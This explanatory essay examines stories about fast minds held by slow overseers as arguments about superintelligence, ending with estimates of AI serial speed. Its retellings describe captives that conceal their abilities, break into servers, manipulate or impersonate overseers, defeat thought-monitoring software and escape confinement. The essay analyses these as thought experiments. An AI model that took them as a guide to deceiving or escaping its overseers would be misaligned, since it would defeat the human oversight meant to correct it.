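# Stories of fast minds and slow overseers as arguments about superintelligence

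## The story of the alien message and the claims inside it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind, usually an artificial one, that far outperforms humans at almost every kind of thinking. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets the threshold at a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time or less. It is hard to picture holding such a mind captive, so some writers have explored the idea through stories, including a group told from the captive's point of view. The captive, or fast mind, thinks much faster and often better than its overseers, the beings who made it or hold it and who control what it sees and does.

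The best-known story of this kind is *That Alien Message*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky published on 22 May 2008 as part of the Sequences, his long series of essays on reasoning. Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence and a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People still argue about the story, and in September 2024 the YouTube channel Rational Animations released an animated version, with a text that Arthur Frost adapted and Yudkowsky reviewed.

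### The plot

The story opens on an Earth much like ours, except that gene selection has raised the average IQ to 140 on our scale. One person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, instead of one in a million. Albert Einstein lived there too and made about the same discoveries, but his work no longer looks exceptional, because several living physicists have matched it.

One night, some stars begin to change one at a time, 1,005 milliseconds apart, each becoming brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. The stars are scattered across the galaxy, yet the light from their changes reaches Earth at regular intervals. Telescopes in high orbit see slightly irregular intervals, which shows that somebody is aiming the changes at Earth. The changes look like binary digits, and most people conclude that they are a message. A few careful thinkers object that this assumes too much, since anyone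 able to dim a star could have sent a message more simply with a big flashlight.

Almost all the brainpower on the planet goes into analysing the sequence, which is very repetitive. The first 32 bits match the next 32 in all but 7 places, where two random strings would differ in about 16. Each block of 32 falls naturally into four groups of eight. After about five hours, at bit number 16,385, the sequence starts approximately repeating itself, and 16,384 bits make exactly 512 blocks of 32. So people conclude that the sequence is a picture with rows 512 cells wide, and that the four groups of eight represent four primary colours.

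That idea soon needs revising. A cell resembles its neighbour in the same row more closely than its neighbour in the next row, which is unexpected in a flat picture on a symmetrical grid. The "colours" also seem to influence which cells depend on which, so they must be more than surface colour. Physicists start inventing theories of physics for universes that might project onto such a grid.

The stars stop flickering after 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, which takes just under seven weeks at the stated pace. The total is half a megabyte, less than a typical phone photo.

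Years pass, and two theories survive. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another ("3+2" in the story). In the other, the grid encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes step by step under fixed rules. Some elaborate models fit the whole sequence closely, but everybody knows they are probably worthless. To test the serious candidates, someone now and then gathers brilliant students who have never seen the data, shows them the first 32 rows, and checks how well their models predict the other 224. The students rediscover both leading theories but find nothing better.

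Ten years after the first grid, the stars start sending a second. It fits small movements of objects in the 3+2-dimensional space, and within 128 bits it is clearly nothing like the next step of any favoured automaton. The physicists can now study motion. One group deliberately looks at only the first 32 rows and writes down elegant equations that predict the rest well. The third grid, another ten years later, carries information about acceleration, which two snapshots cannot show, and forces a major correction. The fourth adds little. The fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as the physicists expected.

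In an aside, Yudkowsky says that whenever anyone in this world tries to build a really powerful AI, the hardware melts. He admits he needs this rule only to keep flesh-and-blood people in the story for seventy years.

The plot then jumps ahead by millennia. The frames have by now shown some of the objects extending tentacles, moving other objects and making signs. The senders are trying to teach humanity to say "rock". They have badly underestimated humanity, which infers that they are not very bright. Evolutionary psychologists work out what sort of creature could be that slow-witted and still develop technology, and they guess at a species whose Einsteins might match human undergraduates. Humanity also becomes reasonably certain that its universe is a simulation on an alien computer. It leaves the simulation's bugs alone for fear of accidentally shutting itself down. Instead, it plans how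 to persuade the aliens to let it out of the simulation, and everyone must pretend to be stupid in the meantime.

The aliens take another million years to explain how to signal back. By then most humans are in cryonic storage and nine cloned geniuses run the Earth. Another hundred million people are born, serve in the crew of nine and are frozen, in about eleven million successive crews, before the plans can begin.

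The story describes the escape in a few lines. Humanity learns the aliens' psychology and persuades them to connect it to their Internet. It works out the network protocols and breaks into some servers, disguising each step as something innocent. It reads a handful of alien physics papers and learns more from the experiments than the experimenters did. Over about a century, it solves the aliens' equivalent of the protein-folding problem, predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Then it sends hidden orders to laboratories that synthesise proteins and uses a plausible story and the equivalent of a million dollars to get an unsuspecting alien to mix the contents of some mailed vials. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better machines, which build still better ones, and the aliens never suspect anything.

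Humanity in the story stands for the AI, and the aliens stand for us. The story never says this outright, but the word "box" reveals it, because people who discuss AI safety use the word for confining a possibly dangerous system. In the comments under an archived copy, one reader asked whether the people of Earth were collectively the AI. Another answered yes and called the story a parable about AI safety research. A further reply made the comparison stronger, saying the people of Earth have only a fraction of the wits and speed that the AI would have.

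### Sixty billion to one

At the end of the story, three days have passed for the aliens since their first words, and half a billion years for humanity. The speed ratio is the subjective time the fast mind lives through divided by the time that passes for its overseers. Half a billion years is about 183 billion days, so dividing by three gives a ratio of about 61 billion to one, if an alien day is as long as ours. At that ratio, humanity lives through roughly 1,900 years in one alien second.

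At this rate the other intervals in the plot convert as follows.

| Event in the story | Time for humanity | Time for the aliens |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between two grids | 10 years | 5 milliseconds |
| Solving the protein-folding problem | about a century | a twentieth of a second |
| Wait until the aliens explain how to reply | 1 million years | about 9 minutes |
| Learning alien psychology and gaining Internet access | about 3.5 million years | 30 minutes |
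| Working out the network protocols | about 580,000 years | 5 minutes |
| The whole affair | half a billion years | 3 days |

To the aliens, the slow series of grids is video from a camera running at nearly 200 frames a second. While an alien pauses to find the next word, humanity has several thousand years to think about the previous one.

Frost's adaptation uses a smaller speed ratio. By the time humanity is ready to act, it has worked for a million years while the aliens have lived through barely three hours, a ratio of about 3 billion to one. Three more alien days pass while the proteins are made. The narrator calls this wait "lifetimes", though at the same rate it would be well over twenty million years. Yudkowsky's original combines the thinking and the waiting into a single span of three days. Both ratios are far larger than the factor of ten in Genewein and colleagues' working description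 of superintelligence.

### What the story was for

The story's last line is about speed, but the essay that contains the story is mostly about evidence. In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), published the day before, Yudkowsky asks how Einstein could have reached general relativity, his theory of gravity, with so little experimental data. A small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit was the one known anomaly that bore on the question, and as far as Yudkowsky knows, Einstein used it only at the end, as a check. Yudkowsky's explanation is that Einstein studied the known laws of physics, saw what they had in common, and asked what a law of gravity would have to look like to belong with them. Einstein was still learning from data, but he got more out of the data he had.

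Yudkowsky then imagines another Earth, where physicists missed this route and patched Newton's theory for decades, until clocks on aeroplanes and measurements of bent starlight forced the right equations on them. People there would insist that nobody could have found the answer from Mercury's orbit alone, not even a "perfect Bayesian superintelligence". (A Bayesian reasoner holds many hypotheses at once, each with a probability, and shifts those probabilities by the rules of probability theory as evidence comes in.)

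*That Alien Message* takes this further by applying it to Einstein. Its stated moral is that even he used the evidence of his senses very inefficiently, and missed the ideal by more than "a million light-years". Yudkowsky then makes a much-disputed claim about how soon a superintelligence watching an apple fall would think of general relativity.

The essay disputes the assumption that because there is a limit on what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of sensory data, that limit must be near what humans already achieve. Yudkowsky reports that he occasionally meets people who bring up this theoretical limit, and he agrees that it exists. One more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. A repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit that is uncorrelated with some quantity carries no information about it. But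 he argues that a limit can still be very high, and compares it to the power output of a supernova, which is limited but still too great for a fireproof suit to help.

The story's argument concerns sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner gets out of a given amount of data. A child who can recognise giraffes after seeing two pictures is more sample-efficient, at that task, than a program that needs two thousand. Yudkowsky places Solomonoff induction at the far end of the scale. This ideal method of learning considers every hypothesis a computer could in principle run, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates all of them on each bit it receives. Genewein and colleagues describe it as the most data-efficient learner, in the sense that it makes the fewest prediction errors on average over all computable environments. No computer can carry it out. Yudkowsky uses it as a standard that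 the civilisation in his story, with its thousands of Einsteins and its ten years per frame, does not come close to meeting.

Yudkowsky explained the next day, in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), why he told the story about a civilisation rather than a machine. He thinks that if he had shown a superintelligence in a box looking through a webcam, readers would have asked how it could know what to make of a two-dimensional picture. They would have imagined a ghost that knows only what someone has told it, and would not have applied even their own ingenuity. When human scientists face the same problem, he thinks, readers start solving it themselves. On whether one machine could do the work of that civilisation, he calculates that if an important insight takes five minutes, a mind awake for sixteen hours a day could have 5,760 of them in a month. He argues that humans have far fewer because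 evolution did not shape their brains for research.

This switch of viewpoint makes the story what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls an intuition pump, a thought experiment built to produce an intuitive judgement. Dennett coined the term as a criticism. In *Intuition Pumps*, a chapter published by John Brockman (1996), he recalls aiming it at John Searle's "Chinese room". In that thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle took it to show that running a program is not enough for understanding. "They're not arguments, they're stories," Dennett says of intuition pumps. He still likes them and makes his own, but warns that people can misuse them. He later defined them as provoking "a heartfelt, table-thumping intuition" in favour of the thesis the teller is defending, a definition Nathaniel Goldberg quotes in a review of Dennett's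 book on the subject.

Readers disagree about how well the alien story works as an intuition pump. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the animation, one commenter called it a really bad analogy for AI risk. Another agreed but still found it a "semi-reasonable intuition pump" for why very superhuman AI would be a problem. Others suspect that the story begs the question by assuming what it should establish.

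### Five claims in one plot

A reader convinced by the story may have trouble saying why, partly because humanity outclasses the aliens in several ways at once. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarises the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and does best on tasks that they can divide and work on in parallel. A quality superintelligence, whatever its speed, can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

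The humans in the story think billions of times faster than the aliens. They are also an entire civilisation with a well-run division of labour, and their ordinary students are as smart as the aliens' best minds. In his closing sentence, Yudkowsky mentions being smarter and thinking faster, but not the size of the civilisation.

The plot also needs more than intelligence. It needs the world to cooperate, and the aliens too. Taken apart, the story relies on five claims:

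1. The mind is much faster than its overseers. All the planning, the theorising and the patient rehearsal fit into three alien days only because each alien second holds nineteen centuries of work. Take the speed away and the aliens have ages in which to notice something, or to lose interest and switch the computer off.

2. Little data suffices. Humanity has the outline of an alien physics after four grids, which together come to two megabytes. More frames follow over the ages, so the later feats rest on a larger stock of observations, but the physicists have done their central work before most of it arrives. The escape itself runs on a "tiny handful" of alien papers.

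3. The recipient can decode the signal. Having enough information in a message is one thing, and finding out how to read it is another. Nobody tells the humans that the bits form a grid, that groups of eight stand for numbers, or that the numbers describe objects in a space unlike their own. They recover all of this from regularities in the sequence, and much later they go on to recover the meaning of gestures and of a word.

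4. The mind acts as one, conceals itself and persuades. Over half a billion years and a hundred million lives, no faction breaks away, warns the aliens or tries a scheme of its own. The whole species plays dumb without a slip. It also has to get the aliens to do two things they would refuse if they understood the situation, which are to open the Internet connection and, later, to mix the vials.

5. Thought turns into physical power. Up to the last stage humanity has nothing except a channel for sending bits. From there it gets to stolen money, to orders at a laboratory, to a package in the mail and finally to self-assembling machines. For this to work, simulated engineering must predict real chemistry well enough that the proteins do what the designers intended, and the aliens' own laboratories and postal service must be quick enough to deliver everything within the three days.

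## Other stories of fast captives and slow captors

The humans in *That Alien Message* have several advantages at once. Other writers have given their captives fewer advantages. One gave the captive only speed, and another gave it understanding without speed. The stories also end differently, and the fast minds do not always want to conquer anyone.

### Speed alone

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gives the simplest version in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He asks the reader to imagine being confined to a house, with only limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly than you. Vinge is almost certain that, given a few years by your own clock, you would think of some "helpful advice" for the masters that also happened to get you out.

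Vinge offers this as an argument against Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology. Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming and that they threatened the human status quo, but he thought people could confine such machines physically, or restrict them with rules, and then examine and use their results safely. Vinge calls confinement "intrinsically impractical", and the locked house is his only argument against physical confinement. His argument against rules, which does not involve speed, is that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous models.

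In Vinge's story, the prisoner in the house is you, no cleverer than you are now. You already speak your masters' language and know how people like them think, whereas Yudkowsky's humans have to work out both from scratch. Vinge calls a mind that is merely faster "weak superhumanity". He suspects that strong superhumanity would be profoundly different, since a dog's mind run at very high speed might never arrive at a human insight.

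At a million to one, a year of your thinking takes about half a minute outside, so you have plenty of time to polish your advice. But if your masters spend a week examining each suggestion before they act on it, as Drexler proposed, you wait 19,000 years for an answer. Vinge expects a weakly superhuman mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. In *Technological Singularity*, another version of the same essay, he adds that after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. At this ratio, a few thousand years is a day or two for the masters. Patient masters could therefore outlast a prisoner whose only advantage is speed.

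*Technological Singularity* also changes how the prisoner gets out, replacing "helpful advice" with just "a way to escape." The first wording makes the better argument because it gives the reader a mechanism to examine, in which the masters receive useful advice and free the prisoner by acting on it.

### Makers and their creatures

By the time Vinge wrote his few sentences about the prisoner, science fiction writers had been describing worlds that run faster than ours for some sixty years. *Great and Small*, the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on changes of scale, lists four stories about miniature worlds with faster time, the earliest from 1932. Theodore Sturgeon and Robert Forward wrote two of them.

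Sturgeon's "Microcosmic God" appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in April 1941. A biochemist called Kidder lives alone on an island off New England. He can turn other people's ideas into working products but has none of his own, and loses patience with the pace of human invention. So he creates the Neoterics, tiny intelligent beings who live so fast that many generations pass in a short time. He forces groups of them to compete, which makes them inventive, and sends them orders by teletype. To show his power, he kills half the population. The Neoterics come to regard his messages as divine.

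The Neoterics also become cleverer than people, as Rubin (2011) recounts in *Vacation in the Golden Age, Episode 22*, a review of the April 1941 issue. Yet they never turn on Kidder, and the villain is his human banker, Conant. Amazing Stories' *Retro Read* quotes Sturgeon's opening, where Kidder has too much power and Conant has taken too much. Conant gets hold of a Neoteric design for a new power source, seizes the island and tries to kill Kidder. Kidder asks the Neoterics for help, and they put up an impenetrable force field. Years later, nobody outside knows whether he is still alive. The Neoterics have kept inventing, and the narrator dreads the day they come out. Kidder rules his creatures for as long as we see him, but everybody else may end up at their mercy.

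Forward's novel *Dragon's Egg* (1980) has fast creatures but no captives. The creatures, called cheela, are the size of sesame seeds and live on a neutron star, the collapsed remnant of a supernova. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, their biochemistry runs on the strong nuclear force, while ours runs on the much weaker electromagnetic force. They live about a million times faster than humans. In 2050, a human crew in orbit notices a suspiciously regular structure on the surface and starts sending simple pictures by laser. The first successful reply comes seventy minutes later, which is nearly two cheela lifetimes of about forty minutes each.

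The crew then transmits sections of its library. The last exchange comes less than twenty-four hours after the first human message, which at a million to one is about 2,700 years for the cheela. By then they have learned to control gravity and have visited the humans' ship. They decide that handing over their technology would stunt humanity's development, so they leave clues to it in hard-to-reach places. The two species part on good terms.

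Forward and Vinge use the same ratio but get very different results, because Forward's cheela can act and run experiments as fast as they think. Vinge's prisoner thinks a million times faster than the captors but must still wait for someone to read a letter.

Greg Egan's *Crystal Nights* (2008) moves Sturgeon's plot into a computer. Aaron (2009), in *Aaron's Story Recommendation of the Week*, calls it a modern updating of "Microcosmic God". The billionaire Daniel Cliff owns a new optical processor, a small crystal that runs a single chain of steps at enormous speed. He wants to evolve a conscious AI on it before a rival does. Julie Dehghani, the researcher he most wants to hire, turns him down. She objects to the suffering evolution involves and tells him that AI is a maze in which speed alone will get him nowhere.

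Cliff goes ahead without her. In a simulated world called Sapphire, his team starves tribe after tribe of crab-like creatures, the Phites, until some of them learn to talk. When Cliff finds them talking about grief, he abolishes death from natural causes. The computer has no room for a growing population of immortals, so he also stops births. He hopes the wish for children will drive the Phites to design a bigger computer in the real world. At full speed, they think millions of times faster than he does.

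Cliff has more control than any other captor in these stories. He can slow Sapphire down, freeze it or rewind it, and software that his team calls the Thought Police reads the Phites' brains and smothers ideas he dislikes. But the Phites learn to rebuild their own brains, and the improved ones start speaking a denser language that his software cannot translate. Cliff freezes their world, devotes the full power of a crystal to the translation and hires a dozen more linguists. After six months they have made no progress. This episode shows more clearly than any other in the genre that slowing a mind down does not make it understandable, because the Phites are completely stopped and the humans, with as much time as they like, still cannot work out what they were saying.

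Cliff unfreezes Sapphire because his rivals are catching up. He arranges for some Phites to keep the old language and recruits one of them, Primo, as an informer. Then he gives the Phites a way to act on the real world through a vacuum chamber called the Play Pen, which has fifty thousand movable microscope tips, lasers, and samples of every stable element. It stands centimetres from the crystals, so signals take almost no time to cross. Within a day, the Phites go from making simple molecules to mapping every family of fundamental particles that human physicists know. Cliff's team cannot keep up, but he has forbidden anyone to slow Sapphire while the experiments run.

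That evening the Phites set off something like the inflation of the early universe and escape into a pocket universe of their own. The Thought Police would have stopped them from copying themselves out through the data link, so they take the crystals with them. Cliff survives with burns over sixty per cent of his body. His chief engineer guesses that the Phites were forty or fifty years ahead of human physics when they left. That is a modest lead given that the day lasted thousands of years for them, although they had to rediscover the physics of our world first.

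A reviewer quoted in Vector's *BSFA nominee* praises the Phites for finding "a third way", neither serving their maker nor setting out to destroy him. The same could be said of the Neoterics behind their shield and of the cheela with their parting gifts. All these creatures overtake humans, and none of them tries to rule us. Their speed and intelligence let them do a great deal, but what they choose to do depends on what they want. Vinge takes for granted that the captive in his house wants to get out. Egan gives his captives a reason, which is that the Phites have learned that somebody made them, let their parents die and took away their children.

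### Understanding without speed

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, tells a story in which time runs at the same speed for captive and captors. In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), a disease has killed everyone on Earth over the age of five except you. A group of kindergarten children has locked you in a cell and told you to help humanity flourish. You would be glad to, but the children are afraid you will get out, so they won't let you show them how to plant food. You have to write instructions instead, and first you have to teach them to read. They also won't bring power tools into the cell, because they can't tell whether you could use them to escape. Tegmark bets that you would try to break out even if you shared the children's goal, because their meddling slows everything down.

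In this story, time passes at the same rate for you and your captors, so you cannot spend ten years preparing for a child's next question, as Vinge's prisoner could. Your only advantages are that you know more and plan better. This is also the only one of these stories in which goodwill alone is enough motive to escape, without any grievance or fear of being switched off.

Another merit of Tegmark's picture is that most adults have some experience of outwitting a five-year-old, whereas nobody has thought a million times faster than a jailer. But the prisoner also has decades of experience in the world outside the cell, while the children have almost none. Much of the prisoner's advantage would come from knowledge gained through that experience, which a newly built mind would need to get from somewhere.

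### The world in slow motion

Nick Bostrom and Andrew Critch leave out the prison and try only to convey what great speed would be like. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a mind running ten thousand times faster than a human one while a friend drops a teacup. To the fast mind, the cup takes several hours to fall to the carpet, and the friend slowly takes on the posture of someone who has dropped something. In that time it can order a new cup, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap.

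Bostrom slightly overstates how long the cup would take to fall. A cup dropped from chest height lands in about half a second, or roughly eighty minutes for a mind running ten thousand times faster, which leaves time for only a short nap. The fast mind still could not catch the cup. *Superintelligence 5* notes Bostrom's suggestion that a fast mind might partly cope with such a slow world by being very tiny or by living in a virtual one. Forward's cheela are tiny and Egan's Phites are virtual, and both get far more out of their speed than the mind in Bostrom's teacup example.

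Critch, an AI researcher, published his version in 2022, after about twelve years of explaining the risks of AI. People kept asking him for a single story of how AI goes wrong. When he gave them one, they thought of a way to avoid that particular disaster and stopped worrying. So he began showing them a film instead, and had tried this on about thirty people. The film, by the photographer Adam Magyar, was shot from a train arriving at a station, and the people on the platform hardly seem to move. Critch then asks his audience to imagine AI systems all over the world deciding and acting ten million times faster than we do.

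Critch described the film as slowed a hundredfold, but a reader questioned this. Magyar reportedly shot at 1,300 frames a second and the video plays at 50, so it is slowed by a factor of 26. The reader also pointed out that the film lasts about two minutes. At a hundredfold slowdown, the train would have stopped in 1.2 seconds, while a factor of 26 gives a more believable 4.6 seconds. A hundredfold slowdown would also require the footage to play at only 13 frames a second, which would look jerky.

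Both factors are far below ten million. At that ratio, one second on the platform would take 116 days to watch, and Magyar's few seconds would last about a year and a half. The film conveys a much smaller gap, and Critch has to describe the rest in words. One commenter thought ten million implausible but a hundredfold quite possible, and believed the argument still mostly worked at the lower figure. The film is at least a roughly accurate picture of a hundredfold gap.

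### The alien message retold

Frost's script for the 2024 animation keeps the flickering stars, the grids and the tentacled aliens, but drops most of the lesson about evidence. Einstein still appears, but without the criticism that he wasted data, and Solomonoff induction and the falling apple are gone. The film keeps Yudkowsky's limit on learning but overstates it as a rule that every bit can at most halve your uncertainty, when a surprising bit can remove much more than half.

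Other changes make the plot easier to follow. The nine cloned geniuses become an unspecified "skeleton crew". The aliens teach humanity to reply after about two thousand more years, where Yudkowsky's took a million. Frost also explains the speed gap, by supposing that a universe with five dimensions allows far more powerful computers than ours does. And his humans have a plain motive for escape, since the aliens could switch off the simulation on purpose. The stolen money and the mailed vials shrink to a few carefully worded emails, which the aliens believe they are getting from one another. Humanity hardly has to persuade anybody in this version, because it can impersonate the people the aliens already trust. (The scientists in Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice* have no such luck, and never fully decode their message from the stars.)

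The smaller speed ratio makes the aliens' equipment more ordinary. A million years at ten years per frame is a hundred thousand frames, and Frost puts the total at 167 minutes of video, so the alien camera records about ten frames a second, while Yudkowsky's needed nearly two hundred. The ratio also makes the channel seem much faster to the aliens than to the humans. The humans complain that one flickering star limits them to one bit per second. To the aliens, who live about three billion times more slowly, that is roughly three gigabits a second, a very fast Internet connection.

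Leaving out the slow-motion pictures, the stories compare like this:

| Work | Speed ratio | Better thinking, or only faster? | Channel to the outside | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sturgeon, "Microcosmic God" (1941) | Many generations in a short time | Both | Teletype to their maker | The creatures shield themselves and Kidder from the world |
| Forward, *Dragon's Egg* (1980) | About 1 million | Faster, and later far more advanced | Laser signals, then spacecraft | The two species part on good terms |
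| Vinge's locked house (1993) | 1 million | Only faster | Limited data access | "Helpful advice" frees the captive |
| Egan, "Crystal Nights" (2008) | Millions, when the captors allow it | Both | The Play Pen | The captives leave and take the hardware |
| Tegmark's prison cell (2017) | 1 | Only better | Talking to the children | The adult tries to break out |
| Frost's animation (2024) | About 3 billion | Both | One flickering star, then the alien Internet | The captives win before the aliens suspect anything |

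Yudkowsky returned to the speed gap in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, this time starting from hardware. Transistors can switch a billion or more times a second, while even a fast neuron fires only about a hundred times. Even allowing a thousand transistor operations for each neuron firing, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a machine could think ten thousand times faster than a person.

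That ratio, ten thousand to one, is the same as in Bostrom's teacup example and about six million times smaller than the one in *That Alien Message*. At that speed, the aliens' three days would last 82 years for their captives, who would have one long lifetime for a plan that took half a billion years in the original story.

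## Speed: how much faster, and faster at what

Yudkowsky and Soares's ratio of ten thousand to one is deliberately cautious. They divide a chip's billion ticks a second by a neuron's hundred firings to get ten million, then divide that by a thousand. Critch and Bostrom both used the full ten million. *Superintelligence 5* lists components ten million times faster than neurons, and communication about two million times faster, among the hardware advantages of digital minds.

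Both speeds are roughly right. But parts that run ten million times faster make a mind ten million times faster only if the machine needs about as many sequential steps per thought as the brain does. If it needs a thousand times as many, it is only ten thousand times faster. The number of sequential steps can be estimated for language models.

### Fifty tokens a second

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil (2024) calculated how long basic operations take on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. One tick of a GPU's clock lasts about a nanosecond, and almost nothing useful happens in that time. On Nvidia's A100 chip, fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Including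 all delays, the A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, for even the smallest such multiplication. A multiplication big enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds.

The multiplications must also run one after another. A large model has around 100 layers, each of which works on the output of the one before, and each layer contains at least two multiplications that must happen in order. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds to produce one token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model cannot start the next token until it has finished this one, so it produces about 50 tokens a second, half the rate at which a fast neuron fires.

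Erdil concluded that there was no meaningful sense in which the models of the day thought faster than people. His calculation does not fully support this, because people don't complete a thought in two firings of a neuron either. He offered a fairer comparison in the comments. The model's 50 tokens a second are perhaps 20 words, while a person typing quickly manages about one word a second, so the model is 20 times faster. Since the chip's clock is 14 million times faster than a neuron, the machine uses about 700,000 times as many sequential steps as the typist to produce the same text. Yudkowsky and Soares allowed for a thousand times as many.

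An engineer who works on AI chips replied that a machine could give each connection its own hardware, as the brain does, instead of using a general-purpose processor. It would have one multiplying circuit for every weight (the numbers a model learns in training). The engineer put the brain's clock at a kilohertz and estimated that such a machine would run one to two million times faster. A model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, the A100's successor. Erdil answered that a single chip with a million billion circuits would cover two square kilometres, and that the time light takes to cross it would limit its clock to about 300 kilohertz. The engineer would have spread the work over some ten thousand smaller chips with optical links.

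That design may be possible, but the engineer's more detailed arithmetic gives a lower speed. A millionfold speedup would need a clock of 6 to 10 gigahertz. The H100's runs at 1.755 gigahertz, which reduces the speedup to between 175,000 and 280,000 times. The engineer also doubted that anyone would build the design, since the same hardware earns more when many users share it at lower speeds.

### The fastest models in 2026

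Cerebras already sells less extreme special hardware, a chip about the size of a dinner plate that holds a model's weights in its own memory and so avoids much of the wait to fetch them. Cerebras reported running Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's frontier model, at 969 tokens a second, 12 times faster than GPT-4o and 18 times faster than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those multiples imply speeds of about 80 tokens a second for GPT-4o and 54 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Erdil's estimate was about right for the ordinary services of the time.

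VentureBeat (2026) reported that in May 2026 Cerebras was serving Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, at 981 tokens a second. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found this was 6.7 times the speed of the next-fastest GPU service and 23 times the median. The median was therefore about 43 tokens a second, a little below Erdil's 50. His number is out of date as a limit, but it is still close to what a typical customer of that model got.

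At 981 tokens a second, each token takes about a millisecond. If a token still needed 200 multiplications in a row, each multiplication could take only about five microseconds, close to the minimum time Erdil gave for a multiplication of any size on the A100. Designers can avoid this limit by using fewer layers, or by having the system predict several tokens ahead and check them together.

Smaller models can run even faster. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted on his blog that Cerebras claimed 2,000 tokens a second for Qwen3-Coder, which he thought was probably the best open coding model at the time. It has 480 billion weights but uses only about 35 billion of them for each token. Erdil's answer to this kind of reply is that shrinking a model to make it faster usually makes it worse, as with GPT-3.5, which was faster than GPT-4 but less capable. Speed also costs money. In February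 2026 Willison calculated that Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 would cost $225 per million output tokens on very long inputs, six times the price at normal speed.

Erdil's conversion puts 981 tokens at about 390 words. People talk at two or three words a second and read at about four. So the fastest service writes almost 400 times faster than a quick typist, about 150 times faster than people talk and about 100 times faster than they read. A more usual conversion for English would nearly double these ratios.

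Writing is only part of answering, though. Digital Today reports that a request to Kimi K2.6 with 10,000 tokens to read and 500 to write took 5.6 seconds on Cerebras and 163.7 seconds on Moonshot's own service. Writing 500 tokens at full speed takes half a second, so even on Cerebras most of the wait was for other things. A person would need about seventeen minutes to read that much text and three more to type the answer, without stopping to think. The same model is therefore about 200 times faster than the person on Cerebras and about 7 times faster on Moonshot's service.

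### Ten seconds and a day

The captives in the stories do their work while their overseers pause, talk things over or sleep. How much they can do in that time depends on the speed ratio:

| Speed ratio | Where the ratio comes from | Overseer's ten-second pause | Overseer's day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Erdil's 50 tokens a second against a quick typist | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 20 days |
| 100 | 981 tokens a second against a reader | 17 minutes | 100 days |
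| 1 million | Vinge's locked house | 116 days | 2,700 years |
| 60 billion | *That Alien Message* | 19,000 years | 164 million years |

A mind that runs a hundred times faster than its overseers has a large advantage in conversation. It could spend seventeen minutes on every reply while seeming to answer after ten seconds, so it would make fewer slips than they do and would seldom be caught without an answer. An overseer who slept on a question would give the captive another month. But people know how to plan for a month, and the overseers could make up some of the difference by adding more people. In *That Alien Message*, humanity spends half a billion years on its escape, which at this ratio would last five million years for the aliens.

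The ratio in that story is also 6,000 times larger than the ten million that comes from comparing chips with neurons. Even a machine that did a neuron's work on every tick of a one-gigahertz clock would fall far short of it. The ratio in Vinge's locked-house story is easier to defend, because the engineer's imaginary machine comes within a factor of six of it. Existing services are about ten thousand times slower than Vinge's prisoner.

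### One fast chain or many slow ones

Erdil's limit of 50 tokens a second applies to a single chain of tokens, each of which depends on all the tokens before it. In the 20 milliseconds one token takes, the chip can advance many other chains for other users. Serial speed is how fast one chain runs, and throughput is the total work done across all chains. A company can raise its throughput by buying more chips of the same kind, but its serial speed will stay about the same.

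Suppose a company runs a million copies of a model, each a hundred times faster than a person. In the aliens' three days, the copies would do about 820,000 years of thinking between them. But each copy would do only 300 days of it, so a plan in which every step builds on the last could contain no more than 300 days of thinking. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out the general limit in 1967: if a fraction *s* of a job has to run in sequence, extra workers can't speed up the whole job by more than a factor of 1/*s*. A ten-year project with one year of sequential work will always take at least a year, however many people join.

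Ten times the speed is more useful than ten times the people. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would. A fast mind can also do a group's work by taking the pieces one after another. One possible exception is that groups benefit from having members who know different things, but the guide suggests that a fast mind could try different approaches at different times.

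Commenters on the guide disagreed about how much science gains from more workers. One used four lists of significant advances to calculate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists had probably grown by about as much, so the total number of advances hardly changed. The commenter blamed organisation, since scientists cannot read or absorb most of what their colleagues produce. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, argued that only harder experiments remained once the simple ones had been published. The cause matters to the stories because a single fast mind that remembered everything it read would avoid much of the trouble with organisation, but it would still run out of easy discoveries, and sooner than people do.

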